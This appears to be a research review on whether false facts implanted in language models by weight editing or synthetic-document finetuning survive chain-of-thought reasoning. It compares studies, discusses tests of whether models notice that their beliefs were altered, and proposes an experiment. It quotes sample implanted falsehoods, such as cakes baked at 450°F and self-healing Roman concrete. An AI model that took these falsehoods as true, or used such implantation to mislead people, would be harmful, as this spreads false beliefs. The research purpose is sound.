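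The researchers group the failures into three modes. In *structural collapse*, the edited model can no longer write a proper reasoning section. The format rate on Vision-R1 was zero after finetuning, training a low-rank adapter, or applying WISE, a method that trains a separate copy of some weights. With WISE, 68% of responses were also repetitive or garbled. Short-answer finetuning damaged Qwen3 in a similar way, but less severely.

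*Shallow internalization* means that an edit works only for the original question. GRACE stores edits in a lookup table and applies one only when the input closely matches a stored entry. On Qwen2.5-VL, a general image-and-text model, GRACE succeeded on 91% of the original questions, but on only 0.2% of rephrased questions and 0.3% of questions paired with a different photograph of the same subject. The model answers from its old knowledge because GRACE never applied the edit.

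*Cognitive dissonance* is the mode closest to reversion. The model describes the image, identifies a conflict with the implanted fact, and answers according to the image. This is easiest to observe with IKE, which puts the new fact into the prompt. The table shows IKE's grounded success with a new photograph of the subject when the image contradicts the edit and when it does not.

| Model | Image compatible with the edit | Image contradicts the edit |
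|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7% | 6.1% |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2% | 10.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to models that can reason against the edit, but their figures don't fully support this. Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as a general model without built-in chain-of-thought reasoning, rejected more edits than Vision-R1 did. A more capable model may give more weight to a photograph than to a sentence that contradicts it, whether or not it reasons in writing. The contradicting image also gives the model evidence for the reference fact, much as the prefixes of Xie and colleagues did. Rejecting a false caption under these conditions is weak evidence of what the model would recall without the image.

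Their own remedy, which gives *CRANE* its name, retrieves the relevant fact instead of storing it in the weights, and trains the model to follow it. It reached 97% grounded success when the image contradicted the edit. For such cases, the training gives full reward only if the chain of thought refers to the new fact and contains a word such as "however" or "despite". The high score shows that a model can learn to write this kind of override, but not that its belief about the picture has changed. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also retrieves the new facts and trains models to reason from them. Both systems avoid reversion by supplying the fact in context, so they don't test whether a fact implanted in the weights would survive reasoning.

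### False beliefs taught through written reasoning

Reasoning-trace supervision also worked in a quite different setting. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) taught Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without chat training, to misread two phrases in programming tasks. The model learned to read "at most n" as "less than n" and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so it took "the 1st smallest" to mean the second smallest.

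The researchers taught each misreading through questions with worked answers and through programs that implemented it. The reasoning in the worked answers stated the misreading outright, for instance that "at most 7" means strictly below 7. The researchers mixed these examples with 1,769 of the original model's own correct answers to other programming tasks. They tried a strong version with 500 examples per belief in each format and a weak version with 100. They measured the beliefs on eight short chains of thought per question, so the test involved reasoning from the start.

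Before training, the model counted from zero in 5% of samples and misread "at most" in 12%. Afterwards it counted from zero in at least 99% of samples with either version, and misread "at most" in 92% with the strong version and 75% with the weak one. These beliefs clearly affected the model's reasoning. But the chains of thought were short, and the model's memory contains less to contradict a rule for reading a phrase than to contradict a false claim about Japan's official language. The experiment also didn't test direct answers separately, so it can't be used to calculate a reversion gap.

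Chauhan and colleagues then tested ways to remove such a belief. The model wrote programming tasks, solved each eight times and trained on the solutions that matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's own programs, the share of correct readings of "at most" never rose above 3%, because those programs contained the same mistake. Training on unrelated tasks didn't restore the correct reading either. When the key came from the model as it was before the false training, the share reached 23% to 58% after three rounds.

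Even training with a correct answer key did little at first to weaken the belief in counting from zero. The procedure used only tasks that the model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. If a model gives the correct answer in 1% of samples, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The procedure therefore never used most of the tasks that could have corrected the belief. The belief hardly changed in one run of six rounds, but in another it began to weaken after a slow start.

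Losing the false belief also didn't always restore the original one. With the weak version, training on unrelated tasks reduced the misreading of "at most" from 75% to 61% in one run, but other wrong answers took its place. Models that did learn the correct reading often picked up a new error. In the list 3, 5, 9, two numbers are at most 7 under either reading. After the correction, models increasingly counted the next number above the limit as well, which would give three. They overcounted in 18% to 38% of samples on such questions.

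## Facts learned from synthetic documents under longer reasoning

Reasoning reversed most of the AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-32B. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues tested facts implanted in the same model by SDF. They made it reason at increasing length before it answered, but its belief in those facts hardly changed.

The experiment used six of the study's 24 false facts, two from each of three plausibility classes. It left out the after-cutoff class, where the model usually has no reference fact to return to.

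| Class | Implanted fact |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes |
| Egregious | Programmers commonly write an "ignore below" comment in their code, and most reviewers skip the part it marks |
| Subtle | If the Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the bedrock would rise by 15 metres a year and limit the rise in sea level |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
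| Before the cutoff | In 2022, a committee advising the US drug regulator voted 12–0 for the ALS drug Relyvrio |
| Before the cutoff | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |

The model answered open-ended questions about these subjects. In every condition, the prompt told it to think critically about the question, the reliability of its knowledge and possible contradictions with other facts. So the experiment gave the model time to reason and also encouraged it to doubt what it had learned.

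### Four ways to lengthen the reasoning

The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in four ways.

1. *Counted steps.* The prompt asks for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking before the answer.
2. *Depth of analysis.* The prompt describes how thorough the model should be, and the more demanding versions ask for long, rigorous reasoning from first principles.
3. *Simulated time.* The prompt asks the model to think out loud for a given time, from five seconds to a full working day.
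4. *Budget forcing.* The researchers fix the exact number of reasoning tokens. A reasoning model normally ends its chain of thought with a special token. If the model tries to produce this token too early, the researchers block it, and if the chain of thought runs over the budget, they cut it off.

The first three methods only prompt the model to reason longer, and it may write more or less than requested. It has no clock, so "a full working day" is only a hint to write a lot. Budget forcing controls the length exactly, but it can stop the model before it reaches a conclusion or make it continue when it has nothing to add. Because the methods have different weaknesses, a result that holds for all four is more convincing than a result from any one of them.

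### Belief at different lengths

None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts, and Slocum and colleagues describe the relation between reasoning length and belief as negligible. They didn't extend the reasoning beyond 1,200 tokens because by then the model was only repeating earlier statements until it reached the limit.

Belief held up under longer reasoning in all three classes of facts when the researchers looked at each class separately. A flat average over all six facts could have hidden a loss of belief in the egregious facts if belief in the plausible ones had grown stronger. With only two facts per class, however, opposite changes in the two could still cancel out. The score also leaves out ambiguous answers, so it wouldn't show whether longer reasoning made the model's answers vaguer.

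Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with the side-by-side comparison, and more reasoning again did little to reduce belief in the implanted facts. This adds to the open-ended result because the prompt now describes the reference fact in detail. On an open question, the model might never think of that fact, however long it reasons.

The researchers also checked how often the model switched between the implanted fact and the reference fact within a chain of thought. It did so in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth on egregious facts but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

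These low rates help explain why length mattered so little. If the model nearly always recommends the first temperature it mentions, another thousand tokens will rarely change its recommendation. Whether the model reasons at all may affect reversion more than whether it writes 200 tokens or 1,200.

The experiment is less informative about that first step. The zero-step condition is closest to a direct answer, but even there the prompt included an instruction to think critically and look for contradictions. If this instruction alone made the model abandon some facts, belief would already be lower at zero steps, and the curve could still be flat after that. A full test of reversion would also need direct answers to the same questions without the critical instruction.

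### The cake transcript

Qwen3-32B had learned that cakes bake best at 450°F. In one published chain of thought, it reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens before answering. It considered both 350°F and 450°F and acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, but decided that 450°F was best.

The model clearly still had access to the reference fact, so training on synthetic documents hadn't erased it, but the training had changed how the model treated it. When the edited Qwen3-32B recalled that people in Japan speak Japanese, it accepted this as true and dropped the implanted answer. In the cake example, the model trained on synthetic documents treated the reference fact as something people commonly say.

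The implanted story may have made this easier. It is about what professional bakers recommend, so it could be true even if most home recipes give 350°F. The model can therefore account for the many such recipes in its training data without giving up the implanted fact. An inverse cube law of gravity is much harder to reconcile with the training data, because it contradicts the physics textbooks.

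According to Slocum and colleagues, the model only occasionally compared the two facts like this, mostly in its longer chains of thought. This transcript is therefore not typical, but it shows that an implanted fact can survive an explicit comparison with the reference fact. In many of the other cases, the implanted fact may have survived because the model never brought up the reference fact.

### How far the result reaches

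The length experiment used only one reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, which came out in April 2025. Much more capable models have come out since. A stronger model might detect contradictions that Qwen3-32B missed, or produce better arguments for the implanted fact.

The two egregious facts tested are among the milder ones in their class. Both concern what people in a profession usually do, and a model could accept either without revising its beliefs about science or major historical events. The full list of egregious facts includes honeybees that break the sound barrier, a Berlin Wall that was not built until late 1989, and arithmetic that changes from place to place. Each of these claims conflicts with many other things the model knows, so a model reasoning at length would have more grounds to reject it. The finding that belief held up in the egregious class is therefore weak evidence about the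 most implausible facts.

The limit of 1,200 tokens, roughly 900 English words, is short compared with the many thousands of tokens that reasoning models often write on a difficult mathematics problem. The researchers reasonably stopped there because repeated sentences aren't further reasoning. But the repetition shows only that this model had stopped producing new material on these questions, and budget forcing may have contributed to the repetition by preventing the model from finishing. A harder task that depended on the fact, such as designing an oven or checking a long calculation, could produce much longer reasoning without repetition and give the model more chances to run into a contradiction.

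The researchers' main caveat is that facts implanted by SDF might be less stable in future models if developers train them to question firmly held beliefs, in order to improve their judgement. The researchers suspect that current reasoning training gives models no incentive to do this. But they also think it possible that most tasks will still not require this skill, so developers won't train for it much.

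Lack of training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-32B needed no special training to reject most of its AlphaEdit edits while reasoning. It seldom rejected facts it had learned from documents. The two experiments used different facts and questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods.

The order of training could also matter. Slocum and colleagues implanted their facts in a model that had already learned to reason. Training a model to reason after implanting a fact could strengthen or weaken its belief in that fact, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

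### Larger models

To find out whether belief weakens as models become more capable, the researchers implanted six facts, again two from each class, in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models believed the facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. Scores on open-ended questions were already close to the maximum and changed little with size, while belief increased with size on the two-option multiple-choice test and the side-by-side comparison.

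Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of finetuning data. If so, that ability makes them better at learning both true and false facts from a few thousand documents.

The researchers ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which is closer to a direct test of reversion than the length experiment. Belief stayed level or rose with model size in both modes. Compared with Llama, the Gemma models and the Qwen3 models without reasoning sometimes scored about 20% lower on the two harder tests. The researchers report these lower scores for Qwen3 only with reasoning off, which suggests that reasoning didn't reduce belief and may have increased it. But they don't report how belief in individual facts changed between the modes.

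Llama 3 70B scored highest among the open models, but the researchers had also used it to develop their pipeline. They can't tell whether facts are especially easy to implant in Llama or whether they had tuned the method to it. The strongest models they tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and the largest of these believed the facts most firmly. OpenAI's finetuning service doesn't accept plain documents, so they trained these models on synthetic conversations instead. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so this result supports the claim about capability but provides little evidence about long chains of thought.

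A capable model might also work out that somebody had changed its beliefs. To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's blog post about SDF before implanting the facts. In a second version, they put the post into the system prompt of models that had already learned the facts. Neither reduced belief. They also labelled every training document as synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious facts but made little or no difference to the more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the labelled documents were false, but they still learned from them.

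These experiments tested whether a model would use such information on its own, or with the post in its prompt. A model might use the information differently after spending thousands of tokens investigating its own training.

### Newer tests with document-trained models

Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact, to compare them with their model that takes facts from a tag. The document-trained models relied on their facts slightly more often than the tag model on questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates, and the difference was larger on practical tasks. So facts learned from documents can influence answers that follow a chain of thought, even in a fairly small model. Because the researchers left reasoning on in all their tests of belief and didn't vary its length, the experiment can't show how many facts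 the models would have asserted only in direct answers.

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) applied SDF to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), to implant a concern for animal welfare. In a separate experiment, they implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B. Their main measures of belief don't involve written reasoning. One compares the probabilities the model gives to "real" and "fictional" as the next word when it is asked which of the two something is. Another is based on the model's internal activations.

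They found that SDF can make models worse at telling real things from invented ones, even when the training documents never mention those things, which suggests a different explanation for facts that survive reasoning. Qwen3-14B originally gave the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company from *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After SDF meant to give the model various unusual behaviours, it gave a 53% chance. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%.

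A model in this condition might keep an implanted fact under reasoning because it has become less able to recognise fiction in general. The tag that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each document should reduce this problem. In a test by Nutter and colleagues, a tag of this kind reduced the average probability the model gave to well-known fictional things being real from 52% to 26%. For things the researchers had invented, the probability fell from 59% to 28%. The tag also weakened the behaviour the researchers were trying to implant.

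To test this explanation, researchers could ask a model trained on the documents about unrelated false claims, with the same instructions and amount of reasoning. If the model rejected those claims but kept the implanted fact, its belief would be specific to what it had learned.

### Models built to study beliefs in reasoning

PS4CoT, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has released models for studying how implanted beliefs appear in a chain of thought. The models learned 50 false facts from synthetic documents, ten in each of five subject areas: nutrition, ecology, pharmacology, legal procedure and software. The facts range from plausible to almost egregious. Each original model has versions trained on 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 documents per area, and matching versions trained on the true form of each fact.

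The first model in the table, PS4CoT's *phi4-reasoning-sdf-false-10k*, started from a Microsoft reasoning model. PS4CoT's *gemma4-31b-sdf-false-10k* started from a newer and larger Google model. The hosting company Featherless gives the figures for a Qwen3 version in *qwen3-14b-sdf-false-1k* (2026). The last row is PS4CoT's *deepseek-r1-8b-sdf-false-3k*. Each score is the share of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on which the model picked the implanted claim.

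| Original model | Documents per area | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10,000 | 13.2% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10,000 | 22.5% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,000 | 9.8% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,000 | 28.7% | 38.0% |

The first three models clearly learned to choose the false claims. The Qwen3 result is surprising because 1,000 documents for ten facts is only 100 per fact on average, although one document can cover several facts. Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least 2,000 per fact. However, picking a claim from a list is easier than raising it in an open answer, and the two projects used different facts. The table also can't show how the number of documents affects belief, because the original model changes from row to row.

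Although PS4CoT made these models to study reasoning, it doesn't state whether they reasoned before choosing an answer. The 89.4% for Phi-4-reasoning could therefore describe direct answers, answers after a chain of thought, or a mixture. It shows that the training worked, but it can't be counted as evidence that the facts survive reasoning.

The collection would allow a better test than the existing ones. PS4CoT's *qwen3-14b-sdf-qa-sft* learned the same 50 facts from questions and answers instead of documents. Researchers could ask this model and the document-trained Qwen3 models the same questions with reasoning on and off, and record both answers for every fact. If only the question-and-answer model reverted, the cause would be the training format rather than the choice of facts. The models trained on true facts could serve as controls.

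The DeepSeek versions are less useful for this because of a fault in training. The software loaded the wrong tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. This removed the spaces between words in the training text, and the trained model writes without spaces too. The fault probably explains much of the model's low score, since it assigns the implanted claim a higher probability than the other possible answers on 74% to 84% of questions when the prompt is readable. PS4CoT recommends the model only for measuring probabilities and internal activations, and warns against relying on the text it writes. PS4CoT's matching question-and-answer model, *deepseek-r1-8b-sdf-qa-sft*, comes from the same faulty setup.

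Because of this fault, the document-trained DeepSeek model can't be compared with the same model as edited directly by Ren and colleagues. If the document-trained version scored low on their test, the cause could be unreadable reasoning rather than a return to the reference facts.

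## Why reasoning restores the old fact in some cases and not in others

Qwen3-32B gave up most of its AlphaEdit edits when it reasoned, but mostly kept the facts it had learned from synthetic documents. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. An implanted fact may conflict too strongly with the model's existing knowledge. The edit may work only for questions of a certain form. Reasoning may bring up related facts that fit only the old answer. Or the model may settle on an answer early and keep it, so that the result depends on which fact it mentions first. These explanations predict different patterns in which facts revert and when.

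### Conflict with prior knowledge

If conflict causes reversion, the implanted facts to which the unedited model gave the lowest probability should revert most often, whichever method implanted them. Results from Slocum and colleagues on 24 false facts give this some support. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false option predicted how well SDF worked (r² near 0.6 on most tests), while the model's plausibility ratings predicted it only weakly.

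This difference makes sense if competition between two answers matters more than how strange a claim sounds. The rating covers only the claim, while the two-option question makes the model choose between the claim and the reference fact. A model can therefore rate a claim as ordinary and still choose a different answer with high confidence.

This correlation is only indirect evidence about reversion, because it concerns belief after training, not how that belief changes when the model reasons. The facts from after the cutoff probably strengthen the correlation, since the false version was often more likely from the start.

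A closer test uses the same training method on two kinds of facts, realistic updates (FictBio) and counterfactual ones. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Qwen3 learned bare facts by training on answers to multi-step questions, without reasoning traces. It gave nearly all the updates of both kinds when answering directly. When it reasoned, it gave 85% of the FictBio updates but only 14% of the counterfactual ones. This looks like an effect of conflict with what the model already knew. But the researchers also trained more heavily on FictBio, with about 55 questions per fact and three answers to each, compared with 30 questions and two answers for the counterfactual facts. Many of the "bare" FictBio facts also came with a short biography of the new office-holder.

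The locate-and-edit results are harder to explain by conflict, because the realistic updates did worse than the counterfactual ones. With all 38 FictBio updates applied, Qwen3 gave only 5% of the new facts after ROME, 10% after MEMIT and 17.5% after AlphaEdit when it reasoned. Competition between answers might still contribute, because the unedited model presumably gives almost no probability to an invented name such as Grace Chihana for Malawi's head of government, having learned a real one. Measuring these probabilities would show whether "realistic" updates are easy for the model to accept.

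Whether an implanted fact survives reasoning depends heavily on the method used to implant it. On the same 38 facts, Qwen3 kept 17.5% under reasoning after AlphaEdit and 98% after answer-only training on multi-step questions with stories. Conflict with the model's prior knowledge may make a fact harder to keep, but it can't explain this gap, because the unedited model's knowledge is the same whichever method researchers use.

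### Edits that work only for some forms of question

The way AlphaEdit works suggests one reason for the gap. The vector k that it records for a subject also reflects the words before the subject. In a chain of thought, the same subject follows different text and produces a different vector k′. The edited layer then outputs

(W + Δ)k′ = Wk′ + Δk′.

The first term is what the unedited layer would produce. If Δ has little effect on k′, the second term is close to zero and the model continues as if nobody had edited it.

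If this is what happens, rephrasing a question should weaken the edit even without reasoning, and it does. On FictBio, AlphaEdit's success rate in direct answers fell from 96.5% on the original questions to 63% on rephrased ones, and on the counterfactual set it fell from 98% to 72%.

The chain of thought should also omit the implanted fact rather than mention it and then reject it as "fictional". This omission occurred when the AlphaEdit version of Qwen3 had to name Estonia's head of state. The published part of its reasoning never mentions Marek Lepp, the implanted president. The model recalls Alar Karis and gives that name.

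AlphaEdit's result on the *Doctor Faustus* question is more mixed, and shows that one edit can work inside a chain of thought while another does not. The model considered both Marlowe, the reference answer, and Shakespeare, the implanted one, as the play's creator. It settled on Shakespeare but gave his main job as "playwright" instead of businessman. The paper describes this as a failure to recall anything about the update, but the model did keep the implanted authorship and only left out the business career.

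Wording can't be the whole problem, though. AlphaEdit kept 63% of the FictBio facts when the researchers rephrased the question, but only 17.5% when the model reasoned about the original question. The evidence is clearer still from a model that learned bare counterfactual facts from about 30 paraphrased questions each, with only the answers as targets. Its success rate was 98% on both original and rephrased questions, so it no longer depended on the wording, but the rate fell to 35% when it reasoned.

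Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many different rewrites of each claim, but this did not consistently improve the results. All the rewrites kept the subject-object format, so they added less variety than synthetic documents do.

The variety of the documents does seem to matter. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. The least varied documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these answered direct questions about as well as the others, but used the fact much less in tasks and questions that only indirectly depended on it. In a chain of thought, the fact also has to come up without a direct request, so variety may protect against reversion in the same way, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

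### Recall of related facts

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question requires no logical steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on two sets of factual questions, 2,000 in total, most of which asked for a single fact. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Reasoning improved pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B on the harder set. These facts were in the weights, but the model rarely produced them without reasoning. A reference fact that an edit has suppressed may also still be in the weights and be easier to recall with reasoning.

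The researchers looked for the cause using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first replaced its chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to fill the same length. This raised accuracy from 21% to 26% on the harder set and from 46% to 55% on the easier one, close to the 28% and 57% it reached with its own reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less. So the model benefits from extra computation before it answers, even if the text is meaningless. On the harder set, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

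Filler text never matched real reasoning over many samples, so the content of the reasoning matters as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning, while meaningless text of similar length helped much less. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after receiving the facts about earlier kings from its own chain of thought.

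The same process could bring back a reference fact after an edit. Changing the model's belief about who is president of Estonia leaves the rest of its knowledge about Estonian politics in place. When the model recalls past presidents and elections, they lead it to Alar Karis. Nothing leads it to Marek Lepp unless training has added new connections, as stories and synthetic documents do. After training with a story, Qwen3 recalled that Lepp had won an election in October 2026 and gave Lepp as the answer. This could explain why facts taught with stories survive reasoning so much better than bare ones.

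False supporting facts can influence an answer too. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in each chain of thought. On the easier set, the final answer was right in 71% of cases when all the facts were correct, but in 32% when at least one was wrong. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce more errors in both the facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains of thought for the same question. This effect could help an implanted fact persist through reasoning, because a model that recalls other details from the false story should be more likely to give the false answer.

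If this explanation is right, belief in the implanted fact should decline as reasoning gets longer, because the old fact has more chances to return. SDF facts showed no such decline. This may be because models don't search their memory very thoroughly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, to think step by step improved its recall by about one percentage point on two sets of factual questions. The instruction didn't help with mathematics, where models already get a lot of practice in reasoning. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved recall further. Such training might make reversion more common, but it could also help a model recall the implanted fact and the details that support it.

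### A simple model of recall

Even if the old fact comes up, the model doesn't have to accept it. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates these two steps separately.

Suppose that the model recalls something about the subject n times during its reasoning, and that each recall independently brings up the old fact with probability q. The old fact then appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the model gives way to it with probability s, the chance of reversion is

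s × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

The table uses q = 0.05.

| Recalls (n) | Old fact appears | Reversion if s = 0.9 | Reversion if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 58% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 10% |

With 20 recalls, the old fact comes up equally often in both cases, but reversion is nine times as common when s is 0.9. AlphaEdit may leave s high because it gives the model no reason to doubt the old fact. In the cake transcript, Qwen3-32B recalled 350°F but treated it as common advice, which is consistent with a low s.

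A flat curve over reasoning length doesn't prove that s is low, because the curve would also be flat if the old fact almost never came up or nearly always came up within the first few sentences.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because everything the model has already written influences what it recalls next. If it starts with 450°F, it will probably mention 450°F again. Suppose that each time the model recalls the implanted fact, the chance that the next recall brings up the old one halves, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. These chances add up to 10%, so the old fact would appear in fewer than 10% of chains of thought, however long they were. When it did appear, it would usually first do so within the first few recalls.

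### Early commitment

If a model defends whatever claim it makes first, turning reasoning on might change its answer, but making the reasoning longer should have little effect. The SDF results fit this explanation: belief stayed about the same as reasoning got longer, and the model rarely switched between the old fact and the implanted one. But those results don't show whether the first written claim determined the answer or whether the model had settled on it before writing anything.

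Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when reasoning models settle on an answer. Their main models were DeepSeek-R1 and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the final answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, read it from the model's internal activations.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
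- A second language model read the text so far and reported whether it had arrived at an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed the answer. For instance, when asked about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe kept predicting the same one with high confidence. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, predictions were poor at first and improved as the text progressed, most clearly for R1.

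Some changes of mind were probably genuine. When the probe was highly confident throughout, R1 reconsidered its position about half as often per step as in other cases. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, then noticed that the question was about Python 3. Its written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

These findings make the AlphaEdit results more puzzling. If a model has already settled on the answer to a simple factual question before it writes, it should give the same answer with and without reasoning, but Qwen3-32B didn't. Perhaps it settles later than R1 does. Boppana and colleagues found that for smaller models trained on R1's output, including one with 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose only late in the reasoning. Or perhaps switching reasoning on changes which answer the model settles on.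 None of the models in that study had implanted facts, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning controls its answer. Jia and Mu took questions that the small model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The model then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Human annotators disagreed with many of the labels in one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases, so the last figure may be too high. But the rate also varied within MMLU, from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

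Models don't stick to every claim that appears in their reasoning. On MMLU, Gemma recovered from nearly four out of five errors inserted into its reasoning. It had already answered these questions correctly, though, and the errors came a quarter of the way through or later. A model with an implanted fact has two competing answers and may be less sure of either, as on a hard question, so the first claim it writes could matter much more. On the other hand, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the inserted errors less often, so reasoning training may make a model less dependent on what it has written.

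Some published examples of reversion after question-and-answer training contradict the early-commitment explanation. In the examples about Japan's official language and Harry Thaw's marriage, the model stated the implanted fact first and then reverted to the old one. Early commitment could still explain why facts implanted by SDF rarely revert.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to implant the same facts in the same model using several methods, then vary how long each version reasons.

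Qwen3-32B would be a good choice because both the AlphaEdit and the SDF experiments used it. Researchers could select 100 facts to which the unedited model gives a wide range of probabilities, then implant them with AlphaEdit, answer-only training, 40,000 paraphrases of one description per fact, and 40,000 varied documents per fact. The last two methods use about the same amount of text, so a difference between their results would suggest that variety caused it. Generating the varied documents would cost about $8,000 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $1,600 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, at the prices Slocum and colleagues report.

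The explanations predict different results for an experiment in which each version of the model would answer the same questions directly, after meaningless filler, and after 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Explanation | Facts that should revert most | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with prior knowledge | Those least likely to the unedited model, under every method | No clear prediction |
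| Form of the question | Those implanted with AlphaEdit or from little variety | A drop when reasoning starts, then little change |
| Recall of related facts | Those without implanted supporting details | More reversion until the old fact comes up nearly every time |
| Early commitment | Those where the reasoning opens with the old fact | Little change after the first claim |

Reversion after filler alone would show that the model doesn't need to write down any related facts to return to the old answer.

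Explanations based on the form of the question and on early commitment predict similar curves, so another test would be needed to tell them apart. The researchers could write the first sentence of a document-trained model's reasoning themselves, so that it starts from 350°F. If the model's implanted facts survive because of early commitment, it should now stick with 350°F. If they survive because varied training made them available in any context, it should usually return to 450°F.

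## From training documents to chat, tasks and criticism

SDF trains a model on articles, reports and textbook passages, but people mostly use the finished model as a chat assistant. Slocum and colleagues found that document-trained models also use most implanted facts in conversations and practical tasks. They usually don't, for example, write 450°F in a magazine article but recommend 350°F to a user who wants a recipe. However, they sometimes reject the same facts when they have to look for mistakes.

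### Using a fact without being asked for it

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B problems where the implanted fact was relevant but did not ask it to state the fact. The practical tasks came with a list of tools and requirements, as if the model were working as an agent.

| Test | Example for the cake fact | How the judge treats an answer that fits either temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Ambiguous |
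| Consequences | Describe safety rules about heat in a commercial bakery | Usually counts as the reference fact |
| Rough estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment | Ambiguous |

On practical tasks, SDF models and models with the fact in their system prompt both acted on the implanted fact at a high rate in every plausibility class except the egregious one. Both methods also led models to use the fact when reasoning about consequences and making rough estimates. AlphaEdit mostly failed on all three tests. The high rates for after-cutoff facts are weaker evidence of implantation than the others, because the unmodified model's answers often matched the false version too.

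The scores for the three tests aren't comparable, because the researchers don't discard ambiguous answers in all of them. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers used 450°F, 5 used 350°F and 75 mentioned no temperature. The score would be 80% by the rule for estimates, which leaves out the 75, but 20% by the rule for consequences, which counts them. The results on consequences are therefore the best evidence that a model brings up its implanted fact without a reminder.

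One of the subtle facts shows what the judge counts as using a fact. The false claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios, an effect that a fictional Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the SDF model planned to build the effect into it and cited Marconi's research. The AlphaEdit model also suggested Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, but left out the invented psychological effect.

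The models then estimated the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model's estimate was $66 million, the prompted model's $23 million and the AlphaEdit model's $23.4 million. The prompted model cited the invented effect as a reason for growing interest in such programmes, but its estimate was almost the same as that of the AlphaEdit model, which didn't mention the effect. A model can therefore count as using a fact in this test if it mentions the fact in its reasoning, even if the fact makes little difference to the result.

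Other tests checked whether the models had only learned to respond to familiar wording. The SDF models had trained on English documents, but they stated the implanted facts just as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question made no difference either. AlphaEdit's edits to Qwen3-32B, by contrast, often failed after a simple rephrasing of the question.

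### Why varied documents matter

This ability to use a fact indirectly depends on how varied the training documents are. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description mostly lacked it, although they answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents. Testing only with direct questions, such as those about baking temperatures, would therefore have missed the difference.

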